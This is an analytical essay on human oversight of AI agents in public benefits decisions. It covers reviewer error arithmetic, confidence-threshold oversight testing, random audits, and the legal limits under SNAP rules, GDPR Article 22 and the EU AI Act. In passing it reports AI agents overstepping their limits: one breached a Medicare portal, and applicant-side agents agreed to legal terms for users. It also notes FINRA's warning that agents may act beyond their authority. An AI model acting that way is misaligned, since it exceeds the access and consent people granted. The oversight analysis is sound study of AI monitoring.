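Ben Green is mainly concerned about what happens when governments assume that human review works. He examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made solely by a machine, 14 emphasise that staff keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement.

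Green argues that none of these approaches reliably protects people. An agency can satisfy a ban on solely automated decisions by having someone sign each one. Staff who have discretion often use it badly. For example, US judges have frequently overridden recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. The documents that require meaningful involvement don't define it, and the measures they suggest, such as explanations, have worked poorly in experiments.

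The rules may then do harm by making a bad system look safe. An agency that does not trust its software can assign a worker to oversee it and use it anyway. Green argues that if an agency expects staff to override a system often, it should improve the system or stop using it.

Oversight rules can also shift blame. Detroit police arrested a man after facial recognition software misidentified him. The software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the chief and the companies more responsible because they had chosen to use the software.

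Before an agency uses an algorithm for important decisions, Green would require it to explain in writing why the algorithm is suitable and to show evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could start using the algorithm only after public review and approval.

The main weakness of this argument is that much of the evidence concerns predictions a judge cannot check, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, whereas a caseworker can often check a wage. Green also acknowledges that staff in Allegheny County overrode many errors. Another objection is that approval takes time, and an office's existing procedure, which may wrongly turn away many people, never had to pass such a test.

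Even so, the trial with Los Angeles caseworkers supports Green's central point. They were experienced and had good reason to answer correctly, yet they left most of the wrong suggestions uncorrected. An office can find out whether its own reviewers do better by mixing drafts with known mistakes in with the real ones and counting how many they catch. It would need to remove the planted drafts before anyone acts on them.

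### Reviewers who no longer do the work

Review may also become less effective over time. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automating part of a job can make the rest harder and erode people's skills. Green applies this point to government, where an agency adopts software because it outperforms staff in some way, then asks the same staff to judge whether the software is right. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that automation bias weakens competence because it discourages people from reasoning and checking for themselves.

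In a benefits office, agents would probably take over simple applications first and pass complicated ones to staff. New workers would then see few of the easy cases that teach them what a normal payslip or household looks like. Experienced workers could review well for years while the office trained nobody to replace them. The office might not notice the problem until the agent failed and staff had to process applications by hand.

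An office can keep staff in practice by giving them a random share of ordinary cases to handle from beginning to end. Handling 500 out of 10,000 applications would be enough, and the office would give up 5% of the automation. These cases would also show how often staff make mistakes, which most tests of agents don't measure for comparison.

### Too few people to check

In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager and security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, told a conference that keeping a human in the loop was "untenable" in government after cuts to staff and contractors. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) quotes him as saying "we just don't have the resources anymore". He wants agents to do the work and report back.

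Under Rojas's conditions, agents would have minimal privileges and would run without a person only in an agency with strong risk management, a careful analysis of its networks and a protected zone between its internal systems and the outside world. Software would monitor the networks and tools continuously.

These measures suit IT security, which is Rojas's field. They could stop an agent that enters a system it has no right to use, like the agent that breached the Medicare portal. But an agent that misreads a payslip stays within its permissions, so network monitoring would show nothing unusual. In benefits work, a person or another system still has to compare the decision with the evidence.

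At the same event, Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, defended keeping humans in the loop. He compared using AI to giving a gun to a child, where the person who hands it over remains responsible for the consequences. His argument is about responsibility and does not address whom an understaffed agency should assign to the job.

Targeted checks can be fairly quick. In one state that Chohlas-Wood describes, experienced caseworkers needed less than five minutes to check only the income in a SNAP case, and about seven and a half minutes for a broader check. The state expected that reviewing cases chosen by three simple rules would reduce its payment error rate by about a quarter. At Chohlas-Wood's assumed $40 an hour for wages and benefits, a five-minute check costs $3.33.

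Which cases reviewers check matters as much as how quickly they check them. In Chohlas-Wood's simulation, 27 states and other jurisdictions started with error rates of 6% or more. Reviewing only the cases AI flagged brought 19 of them below 6%. Adding a risk-based search of unflagged cases raised that number to 26, because reviewers could then look for errors that AI had missed.

### How many errors remain after review

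Suppose an agent decides 10,000 cases and gets 5% of them wrong, which is 500 errors. The office flags a fifth of the cases as doubtful, and this fifth contains 60% of the errors. Staff then review the flagged cases and correct 70% of the errors they see:

1. The office flags 2,000 cases, which contain 300 errors.
2. Reviewers correct 210 of these and miss 90.
3. The 8,000 cases that nobody reviews contain another 200 errors.
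4. In total, 290 errors remain.

At ten minutes a case, the review takes 333 hours, or about eight weeks of full-time work for one person. In general, if N is the number of cases, e the share that are wrong, f the share of errors in the flagged cases and c the share of those that reviewers correct, then

errors remaining = N × e × (1 − f × c)

Perfect reviewers would still leave 200 errors, because they never see the other 8,000 cases. The formula also makes it easy to compare policies:

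| Oversight policy | Hours of review | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 0 | 500 |
| A random fifth, reviewers correct 70% | 333 | 430 |
| The flagged fifth, reviewers correct 70% | 333 | 290 |
| The flagged fifth, perfect reviewers | 333 | 200 |
| Every case, reviewers correct 70% | 1,667 | 150 |

Reviewing flagged cases is three times as productive as reviewing cases chosen at random. Reviewing the flagged fifth takes about 1.6 hours per error corrected, while reviewing the other 8,000 cases would take about 9.5. The real figure for those cases could be higher, because only one in 40 is wrong and reviewers who rarely find mistakes may stop looking for them.

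These results depend on reviewers correcting 70% of the flagged errors. If they did only as well as the Los Angeles caseworkers who saw wrong suggestions, they would correct about 56 of the 300 flagged errors and leave about 444 errors in total. The office would still spend 333 hours on review and could still report that a person had checked every doubtful case.

Reviewers may also change decisions that were right. If they did so in 2% of the 1,700 flagged cases that were correct, they would add 34 errors, bringing the total to 324. Chohlas-Wood warns that false flags could also delay approval or lead to burdensome requests for more documents.

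The total also counts all errors equally. An office that cares more about wrongful denials than small overpayments could review every denial, even if reviewers would find more errors by checking flagged cases elsewhere.

### Choosing an oversight policy and testing it

In practice, an office does not know in advance how many errors its flags will find. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, propose a way to measure this before an agent starts work. Most of them work for Scale AI, which sells data and testing services for AI. READY stands for Reliable Enterprise Agent Deployment, and the method works like this:

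1. The office sets a reliability target, which is the share of cases that must come out right after any human review.
2. The agent handles a sample of cases with known answers and states its confidence in each result.
3. Using half of the sample, the office looks for the cheapest oversight policy that meets the target. In the simplest version, the policy is a confidence threshold. The office accepts results above it and sends the rest to a person.
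4. The office fixes the threshold and applies it to the other half of the sample, which it has not used until then. The policy qualifies only if these new cases support the target with 95% confidence.

In the last step, the office needs to test the threshold on a different set of cases, because it may have looked best on the first set partly by luck.

Chatrath and colleagues tried the method on 750 questions about hospital patients, such as whether someone in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a scan. The agent had to search the patient's record, apply the medical standard and answer yes, no, too little data or medically ambiguous. The target was 76%. Two agents had almost the same accuracy on their own but needed different amounts of review:

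| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Cases sent to a reviewer | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Accuracy on the cases it kept | 84% | 78% |
| Estimated accuracy with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower limit of that estimate | 82.6% | 79.7% |

GPT-5.4 needed a third more human work than Sonnet 5 because its confidence predicted its mistakes less accurately. Of the answers GPT-5.4 was confident enough to keep, 22% were wrong, compared with 16% for Sonnet 5.

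Both agents ended up well above the target. Chatrath and colleagues aimed higher than the target, at 81%, on the first half of the sample because policies that only just meet a target often fail on new cases. Across the various targets they tried, this margin raised the share of policies that qualified from 46% to 95%. An office that chose cases for review at random would have to send nearly half of all cases to a person to reach 81% with either agent. Using the agents' stated confidence therefore saved a good deal of review work, especially with Sonnet 5.

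The agents' stated confidence was sometimes of little use for choosing which cases to review. Gemini 3.1 Pro used five confidence levels across all its answers, and only reviewing every case met the target. Another agent, running on GLM-5.2, seemed to need review in only 10.9% of cases. Its estimated accuracy with review was 76.2%, just above the target, so an office that looked only at the estimate would have approved it, but it failed because the lower limit was 72.5%, below the target.

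#### The missing reviewers

No one reviewed the escalated cases in this study. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that a reviewer would get 90% of them right and calculated the combined accuracy from that:

overall accuracy = share kept × accuracy on those cases + share reviewed × reviewers' accuracy

For Sonnet 5, that is 0.704 × 83.8% + 0.296 × 90%, or about 85.6%. The assumption may be too generous, because cases where the agent has low confidence may also be hard for people, and a reviewer who sees the agent's answer first may accept it without checking.

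The researchers therefore also calculated how accurate reviewers would have to be for each policy to qualify, which was 67.7% for Sonnet 5 and 80.5% for GPT-5.4. An office could use these figures as a minimum standard for its own staff. The Los Angeles caseworkers got 76% of their questions right with the best chatbots. That would be enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's, though the result might differ for medical reviewers and medical questions.

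The reviewers' accuracy also limits the accuracy of the whole system. If reviewers are right 90% of the time, and the agent does no better on the cases it keeps, review cannot raise overall accuracy above 90%. The reviewers' workload rose steeply well before that limit. To reach a target of 85% accuracy, every agent in the study had to send more than 90% of its cases to a person.

Even the 76% target may be too low for decisions about people's income. With Sonnet 5's policy, about 14 cases in 100 would still be wrong, and no person would have seen 11 of them. Agents' confidence is also more reliable in some kinds of work than in others, so an office needs to repeat the test on its own files.

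The method is harder to apply when a person approves actions during a case. The office can use saved runs to test a threshold applied at the end of a case, because the threshold doesn't change what the agent did. But if a worker rejects the letter to the son's employer, the rest of the case may go differently, so the office has to run the agent under each oversight policy with real or simulated reviewers. It also has to repeat the test when it changes the agent's model or tools, or starts to receive a different mix of cases.

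### What a random audit can prove

Once an agent is in use, the office needs to know how often it is wrong in cases that no one reviews. The office can estimate this by checking a random sample of cases, and a fairly small sample is enough to rule out a high error rate. Reviewing flagged cases doesn't provide this estimate, because reviewers see only the cases that the flags select.

Suppose an auditor checks 300 randomly chosen cases and finds no errors. If the true error rate were p, the chance of this happening would be (1 − p)^300. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 1%. The office can therefore say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below about 1%. As a rule of thumb, the limit is 3 divided by the number of cases:

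| Cases checked | Errors found | Error rate is below, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

Proving that an agent errs in fewer than 1 in 1,000 cases takes ten times as many checks as proving that it errs in fewer than 1 in 100. An office with few auditors can therefore rule out a bad agent fairly easily but will struggle to confirm an excellent one.

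In the example with 10,000 cases, the 8,000 that nobody reviewed contained 200 errors, or 2.5%. If the auditors missed nothing, an audit of 300 of those 8,000 cases would find seven or eight errors on average, and the chance of finding none would be less than one in 1,000. At ten minutes per case, the audit would take 50 hours. A thorough audit with new interviews, like those in SNAP's audits, would take longer.

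The calculation assumes that auditors recognise every error. If they catch only 70%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 shows that the error rate is below about 1.4%, not 1%. Auditors are also susceptible to automation bias, so they should reach their own decision from the original documents before they see the agent's.

The overall result can be good even when there is a problem in a small group. If 15 of the 300 applicants do not speak English as their first language, finding no errors among them shows only that the error rate for that group is below about 18%. To lower that limit to 1%, the office would have to check 300 cases from the group. Denials need their own sample for the same reason.

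## Which decisions the law allows an institution to hand over

Whether an office has the right to let an agent make a decision depends on who has the legal power to make it, what procedure the office owes the person affected, and what duties come with using the software. The office might not have that right even if an audit proves that the agent makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

These questions have separate answers. If a qualified worker signs Dana Reyes's denial, the right person has decided. The denial is still defective if the letter gives no reason, and the state may have broken federal rules if it never sought approval for the agent.

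### Who has the power to decide

#### Public employees in SNAP

The SNAP statute (govinfo) requires the state staff who certify households to belong to a merit system, in which agencies hire and promote people for ability rather than political connections. Certifying a household means finding it eligible and setting its benefit. eCFR's *Program administration and personnel requirements* also requires these employees to conduct the interview and bars volunteers and other outsiders from interviewing or certifying applicants. There are a few exceptions, such as for disaster victims.

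Both texts are about people. The more natural reading is that only merit employees may certify anyone, which would exclude software as well as other workers. A state could argue instead that software is not personnel, so a rule about personnel cannot stop an agent from certifying anyone. The Food and Nutrition Service, the federal agency that oversees SNAP and became the Food and Nutrition Administration in June 2026, has told states that their bots must comply with the merit-staff rule.

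Its memo, Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Advanced Automation in SNAP* (2025), separates software that states need only report from software that needs approval in advance. It lists examples that states only had to report, including these four, which all use rule-based automation:

| State | What the software does | What staff do |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia | Fills in certain renewal applications and flags mismatches | Review the case and renew the household |
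| Illinois | Processes a household's periodic report if nothing has changed | Handle reports that are incomplete or show changes |
| New Mexico | Registers an application if the system already knows the applicant | Register everyone else |
| Texas | Compares death records with the case files and, on a perfect match, triggers a notice of adverse action to a one-person household | The memo mentions no role |

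The Texas example shows that federal officials accept some software that starts the process of ending benefits without a worker's judgement. But the Texas software acts only on whether a single fact matches. The memo describes rule-based automation as following "non-discretionary logic", and that description does not fit an agent that estimates income from an old payslip.

States need approval before they use AI, or software that flags cases for extra review, as Michigan's MiCARA does. A state must show how it will limit bias and explain how the tool will affect access to the programme and the duties of merit staff. It must also explain how it will audit the tool's individual actions when someone appeals, which an office can hardly do without an execution record. If the state wants to depart from the statute itself, it must run a demonstration project with a robust evaluation and no added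 cost.

The memo lacks the force of law, so a court could disagree with it, but the statute and the regulation bind states either way.

The merit-staff rule may be loosening. In March 2025 the US government's personnel office advised that states may choose how to staff their programmes unless another law requires a specific method. SNAP has such a law, so it is unclear whether the advice changes anything. In *Merit Personnel and Waivers* (2026), the Food and Nutrition Service says it is still reviewing that question, but it invites states to propose projects in which non-merit staff certify households. Local offices have a reason to be interested, since North Carolina's health department links its update on the rules to counties' continuing trouble with staffing in a letter to them, *Merit Based Requirements for Eligibility Determination Functions for FNS SNAP* (2025).

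Such projects would change who employs the person making the decision, but would not by themselves allow a state to replace that person with an AI agent.

#### A letter that was not a decision

Even where no statute specifies which staff must make a decision, a court may have to determine whether anyone made one, as the Federal Court of Australia did in *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018).

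A taxpayer, Mr Pintarich, had asked the tax office to waive the interest on his debts. An officer typed some details into a computer template, which produced a letter agreeing to accept a lump sum of A$839,115.43, described as a payout figure that included interest. Pintarich paid on time, with money his bank lent him after seeing the letter. The tax office later waived only part of the interest and said that the letter was not a decision on his request. The officer had not checked the letter's text, and he had wrongly believed that he lacked the authority to waive so much.

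Two of the three judges agreed that the letter naturally meant the payment would settle the debt, but they still ruled for the tax office. In their view, a decision requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an act that expresses it, and the officer had reached no conclusion about the interest. They accepted that the result might seem unfair but thought such mismatches would be rare.

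The third judge, Justice Kerr, doubted that such cases would stay rare. Australian agencies already made bulk decisions by computer, with people involved only if someone sought a review. He argued that an agency should not be able to disown a letter that anyone would take for a decision just because its officer had intended something else. The Tax Institute (2018) reports that the High Court refused to hear a further appeal. Huggins (2018), in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*, treats the case as a test of whether traditional legal doctrines still suit the digital age.

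Justice Kerr's doubt has more force when an agent writes a new letter for every case. Suppose an agent sends Reyes an approval that no worker has considered. If an American court followed the Australian majority, the office might be able to withdraw the letter because no one had decided anything. A denial sent the same way might leave her application undecided, with nothing to appeal. Under Justice Kerr's approach, she could rely on the approval or challenge the denial.

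The majority was interpreting one power in tax law and accepted that its general description of a decision might not fit every issue, so a court could treat a fully automated denial differently. Legislators can remove the doubt by expressly giving software the power to decide. Justice Kerr cites Australia's Business Names Registration Act 2011, under which a computer program can make decisions that count as the agency's own.

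#### Doctors and insurance denials

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, bars health insurers from letting software deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may determine medical necessity, after considering the treating clinician's recommendation and the patient's history and circumstances.

The ban on software does not mention approvals, so the law seems to allow an agent to grant clear requests for prior authorization at once and pass the rest to a doctor. However, the sentence about who determines medical necessity could be read more broadly. A wrong denial can harm the patient's health, so it makes sense to restrict only the agent's denials, a one-way limit like the one on SNAP's check for urgent need.

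The ban on delay also matters. An insurer's agent that keeps asking a clinic for more documents could break the law without refusing anything.

### What the office owes the applicant

The US Constitution requires "due process" before the government takes away a person's property. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the Supreme Court applied this to welfare, ruling that New York City could not stop a family's payments without first offering a hearing. The city had to give recipients timely notice with reasons and let them present evidence and question hostile witnesses. The person deciding had to be impartial, rely only on the law and the evidence at the hearing, and state the reasons for the result. That person could have worked on parts of the case before, but could not have taken part in the decision under challenge.

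*Goldberg* does not settle who or what may make the original decision, but an agency must be able to explain that decision to meet the ruling's requirements. A letter stating that the household's income was too high gives Reyes little to contest if it does not mention the three-month-old payslip. If the agent that drafted the denial also summarises the case for the hearing, it may repeat its own misreading. *Goldberg* concerned officials and does not establish whether software may do both tasks.

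In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing. It weighed three things:

1. how much the person stands to lose;
2. how likely the procedure is to take the benefit away by mistake, and how much extra safeguards would help;
3. the government's interest, including the cost of those safeguards.

An agent's error rate and the share of errors that reviewers catch are both directly relevant to the second point. An agency that has measured neither would find it harder to defend its procedure.

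*Goldberg* protected people who were already receiving benefits, and the Supreme Court has not settled whether first-time applicants have the same constitutional right. Reyes does not need that right to get a hearing, because the SNAP statute requires a fair hearing for any household harmed by a state's action. But the statute protects her less than it protects current recipients. If a state cuts a household's benefits during its certification period, a household that appeals in time normally keeps the old amount until the hearing decision or the end of that period. Reyes has no earlier benefit to keep, so her household receives no SNAP benefits while she waits.

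The statute also requires the office to tell every applicant clearly, in writing, what she must do to complete the process. A vague letter asking for "recent proof of income" could therefore violate the statute, whether an agent or a worker wrote it.

### Europe's rule on automated decisions

European law deals with automation more directly. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions made solely by machine. In a judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, CJEU (2023), the EU's highest court, set out three conditions for the rule to apply:

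1. There is a decision.
2. It rests solely on automated processing.
3. It has legal effects for the person or affects her in a similarly significant way.

Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* explains that the court treats the article as a prohibition in principle, which protects a person whether or not she objects. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let her obtain human intervention, give her point of view and contest the decision.

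A refusal of benefits has legal effects, so a European agency would normally need a law authorising it to let an AI agent make that decision by itself.

#### When a score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the SCHUFA judgment as OQ after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked the agency what data it held. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its methods, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its business partners made the actual decisions.

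The court disagreed. It read "decision" broadly, so that the term can include the result of calculating whether someone is likely to repay a loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led banks to refuse the loan. Because the score played a determining role, calculating it was itself an automated decision under Article 22.

The German court had also worried about a gap in protection. If only the bank counted as making a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scoring under the rules on automated decisions, and the bank could not explain it because it lacked the information. A benefits agency that buys recommendations from a software company could create the same gap. The company could say that the agency decides, and the agency's staff could not explain the recommendation they accepted.

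Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the result depended on a factual finding about how banks used the score. The same score might not count as a decision if banks treated it as one consideration among many. The judgment also concerned a score that one company supplied to another. Its reasoning seems to extend to an agent and a caseworker in the same office, but the court did not have to decide that.

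#### Britain's change of approach

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* has since loosened this rule by replacing Article 22 with new provisions. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Merely signing a decision is not meaningful involvement under that wording, but how much thought or checking is enough remains unclear. Ministers may settle this by regulation for particular kinds of case.

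Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change as a move from a general prohibition to permission with safeguards. The new provisions apply to decisions made since 5 February 2026. An organisation must tell people about significant automated decisions and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The UK's privacy regulator, the ICO, presents the reforms in its *Statement on the commencement of the Data (Use and Access) Act (DUAA)* (2026) as an opportunity for businesses to innovate while keeping good protection for personal information.

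Mondaq's *UK data reform becomes reality* notes that the UK's new regime for automated decisions does not cover those involving special category data, which includes health data. Benefits files often contain medical evidence, so a British agency could more easily automate a decision about income than one about disability.

The EU is also revising its privacy law. The Council of the EU announced the member states' negotiating position in October (*Digital rulebook*, 2026), and White reports that talks with the other EU institutions come next (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). Until those talks produce a new law, the existing Article 22 still applies.

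### Duties that come with the software

Some rules apply to an agent whether it decides or only advises. Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which binds federal departments, covers technology that assists an official's judgement as well as technology that replaces it. A department must complete an impact assessment, which assigns the system to one of four impact levels. At the two highest levels, a person must make the final decision. The directive also requires departments to explain decisions and tell people how to challenge them.

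The Government of Canada tells any department considering an agent to check whether the directive applies. Its guide to agents sets no new limits on who may decide, so departments have to look for existing limits in the directive and in the law governing each programme.

The EU's AI Act classifies some uses of AI as high-risk. They include judging whether someone qualifies for essential public benefits, assessing most people's creditworthiness, and setting prices for health insurance. The Act divides the duties between the company that supplies a system and the institution that uses it:

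| Who | Main duties on human oversight |
|---|---|
| Supplier | Design the system so that people can understand its limits, stay alert to automation bias, override its output and stop it |
| User | Give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell people when it helps to make decisions about them |

The Act does not generally forbid a high-risk system from making the decision. But an agency could meet the Act's oversight duties and still violate Article 22 of the GDPR, or lack the power under national benefits law to delegate the decision. Some systems that only do a narrow clerical or preparatory task can fall outside the high-risk category, unless they profile people. An agent that only converts letters into text might qualify for this exception, while one that estimates income and recommends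 a denial almost certainly would not.

These duties do not apply yet. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An agency that introduces an agent in the meantime still has to comply with the GDPR.

#### Banks and other regulated firms

Financial supervisors have mostly applied firms' existing duties to agents and have not listed decisions that only a person may make. FINRA, which supervises US brokers, warned in its 2026 oversight report that agents might act without human approval or exceed the authority a user meant to give them. It suggested that firms monitor what agents can access, track their actions and consider where a person should oversee them.

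In November 2025, the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines that cover agents along with other AI. Boards and senior managers would be responsible for overseeing AI risk. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems and apply stricter controls where the risk is greater.

Singapore followed this in January 2026 with a voluntary framework for agents in all sectors. It advises organisations to limit an agent's powers before launch, make people meaningfully accountable for it, and require approval at important points, such as before an irreversible action. A bank that follows this advice may be able to let an agent close simple money-laundering alerts, but the bank still answers to its supervisor for any the agent closes wrongly.

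Governments know that these rules are incomplete. In *Governing with agentic AI*, officials agree that agents' capabilities are developing faster than the arrangements for governing them.

### The Reyes application under SNAP's rules

Federal guidance does not explain step by step what an AI agent may do in a SNAP case. The closest detailed guide is the Food and Nutrition Service's *Use of Nonmerit Personnel in SNAP Administration* (2024), which covers private contractors and lists what people outside the merit system may do. The agency became cautious after earlier experiments in which contractors lacked expertise and many people handled each case. These problems cost the federal government a lot of money and harmed many applicants.

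Applied to the twelve steps, the guidance on contractors and bots suggests this division:

| Steps | What the guidance allows | What it suggests for an agent |
|---|---|---|
| Read the form and record the date (1–2) | Contractors may scan forms but not register applications. New Mexico's bot may register known applicants. | It could do both if the state obtained approval |
| Check for urgent need (3) | Contractors may screen households but not enter anything that affects eligibility | It suggests a track, and a worker chooses |
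| Check completeness and ask for proof (4–5) | Contractors may pursue papers that merit staff have listed as missing, but not decide whether the file is complete | A worker confirms the list before the agent writes |
| Gather evidence (6) | Contractors may run data matches and leave notes for a worker | It could do the same within data-sharing agreements |
| Arrange the interview (7) | Contractors may book and rebook it but not send a notice that the applicant missed it | It books, and a merit employee interviews |
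| Settle the household and income (8–9) | Georgia's bot may fill in some renewals for a worker to review | It drafts, and a worker accepts or changes the entry |
| Decide and notify (10–11) | Only merit staff certify, and notices about eligibility are also theirs | It drafts both, and a worker decides and sends the letter |
| Handle the appeal (12) | Contractors may supply a blank form for requesting a hearing | It could supply the form, but would need approval to do more |

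This division is stricter than one based only on how much harm a mistake could do. Before anyone asks Reyes for a payslip, someone must decide that her file is incomplete, and the guidance leaves that judgement to merit staff. An office that considered only harm might let an agent make the request by itself.

New Mexico's bot also shows that software is sometimes allowed to do more than a contractor. The bot may register an application, which the guidance forbids a contractor to do. It can only follow a fixed rule, and it sends every unknown applicant to a worker. An office could do the same for Reyes, with ordinary code entering the filing date and an agent only reading the form.

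#### An agent on the applicant's side

Reyes might want to hand her part of the procedure to an agent too. *How should AI agents help people manage benefits?*, by Propel, which makes an app for benefit recipients, describes a test in which leading agents found the right website and started a SNAP application. They also entered some information incorrectly and agreed to legal terms for the user.

The SNAP statute requires an adult representative of the household to certify, under penalty of perjury, that the application is true. A household may name another adult to represent it if that person knows enough about its circumstances. An AI agent does not qualify as either. If Reyes's agent ticked the box for her without showing her the text, she could face questions about a statement she had never read.

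In 2015 the tax software company Intuit submitted SNAP applications by fax and named itself as the applicants' authorised representative. States received applications full of symbols, and Intuit soon closed the service. Propel recommends that AI agents prepare applications but that the applicant sign them and review any information that could affect her eligibility.

### When a recommendation becomes the decision

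In most of these arrangements, the agent recommends and a worker decides. If the worker accepts almost every recommendation, there are two ways to judge whether the worker or the agent is really deciding.

One approach is to look at who has the legal authority and formally exercises it. On this view, the worker decides when she signs, however much she relied on the agent. Reyes then knows whose decision to appeal, and the office knows which signature makes a denial valid. This approach also fits how institutions worked long before AI, when senior officials signed letters that others had prepared.

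The alternative is to look at what determines the outcome, as the CJEU did with SCHUFA's score. Under this test, a recommendation to deny counts as the decision if it leads to a denial in almost every case. Without this test, an institution could avoid the rules on automated decisions by having someone click to approve each recommendation. But nobody can tell from the software alone whether the rules apply, because that depends on how people use it, which may differ between two offices with the same agent.

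A high rate of acceptance is also ambiguous. Suppose an agent recommends 1,000 denials, and careful workers overturn 70% of the wrong ones:

| Wrong recommendations | Accepted by careful workers | Accepted by workers who never check |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 96.5% | 100% |
| 10 | 99.3% | 100% |

As the agent becomes more accurate, careful reviewers accept more of its output, so their acceptance rate approaches that of reviewers who approve everything without checking. If courts relied on that rate alone, they could treat the decisions of an office with a very accurate agent as fully automated even though its staff read every file.

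Better evidence would show whether workers open the payslip, have time to read it, may disagree without penalty, and reject wrong recommendations that the office has planted as a test. This evidence would also help to establish "meaningful human involvement" in Britain. An office that records only the final click could not provide it.

*Pintarich* complicates the first answer because the majority held that a decision requires the official to reach a conclusion. A worker who signs off on a batch of 200 denials without thinking about any of them may not have decided anything in that sense. Under Justice Kerr's approach, the denials would still be decisions that applicants could challenge.

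The SNAP statute requires a merit employee to certify Reyes's household, so an office cannot use the agent's influence to justify leaving that employee out. But the employee's signature is little evidence that Reyes received a fair decision, and the agent's influence matters more to that question. An office can satisfy the statute and treat Reyes fairly only if the employee who signs has also looked at the evidence.

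An agent's role can shift from advising to deciding without any change to the software. The Government of Canada warns that staff under pressure may gradually come to treat an agent's recommendations as decisions. An office might launch an agent lawfully, later cut the time for each review, and within a year be making decisions with no meaningful human involvement.

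## Who answers for mistakes and how they are put right

When an office makes a wrong decision with an agent's help, someone has to correct it, and someone may have to pay for the harm. An appeal can correct a single decision, but software can repeat one mistake in thousands of cases, and governments have been slow to correct mistakes on that scale.

### Why one fault can harm thousands of people

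A clerk who misreads a rule harms only the people on her own caseload, and a supervisor may notice that her decisions differ from her colleagues'. If the misreading is in the software, every office makes the same mistake, so supervisors can't find it by comparing decisions.

The fault also affects people faster than their complaints can be resolved. In late 2016, Australia's welfare department was sending out 20,000 automated letters a week about possible overpayments. At that rate, if the first successful appeal took three months, 260,000 letters would have gone out by then.

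Complaints arrive one at a time, so staff can treat each as an isolated mistake and leave the underlying fault uncorrected. Many people never complain, because they have moved house, do not understand the letter or assume the computer is right.

Michigan's MiDAS and Australia's Robodebt are the best-documented examples. Both systems followed fixed rules and were not AI agents.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

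In 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to find fraud. The agency needed money. It had owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, and state auditors thought it might have missed millions of dollars in overpayments (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*).

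MiDAS compared what claimants reported with what employers reported, and treated a mismatch as fraud. Northern Express describes a woman named Martin who had a part-time job while she claimed benefits. Her employer paid her every two weeks, but she had to report her income weekly, so she reported half of each payment for each week. Her employer reported her actual pay for each week. The figures did not match, and MiDAS found fraud without any human review. It took her a year and a half to clear her name, and she did not learn what she was accused of until the end.

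A mismatch may show that the agency overpaid someone, but not that the person lied. MiDAS nevertheless made both findings, and the agency demanded roughly five times the benefits it had paid, according to Daily Press. Claimants had little chance to explain because they had to choose from a list of prepared answers, as Steve Gray, a lawyer who helped unemployed people, told Michigan Public (2015).

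Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency sometimes collected money from people who had appealed. The Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022) describes how the agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He protested in time, but the agency took his tax refund in June 2015. That September, it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits and had hidden nothing, and it later returned the money.

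#### How many findings were wrong

The most widely quoted figure is that MiDAS was wrong 93% of the time. It comes from a review of only some of the cases, as Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports. The agency later rechecked every case from October 2013 to August 2015 in which it had imposed a fraud penalty and the claimant had not appealed. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives the results:

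| How the agency made the finding | Cases | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then passed to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed about 44,000 findings across the two groups, or 70% of the total. The groups may have differed in other ways, but almost half of the findings that had gone to an investigator (second row) were still wrong, so human review did not reliably prevent errors.

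The agency also says that in most of the reversed cases the person had been overpaid but had not intended to commit fraud. If that is right, many of these people still owed money.

#### Warnings and compensation

A group of claimants sued in 2015, saying that the system automatically penalised people whenever it found a discrepancy (Metro Times, *Criminalizing the unemployed*). The agency stopped issuing automated fraud findings that August, nearly two years after they began. In April 2016, state auditors found that the agency still needed to explain better to people why it had accused them (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). The agency did not finish rechecking the old cases until August 2017.

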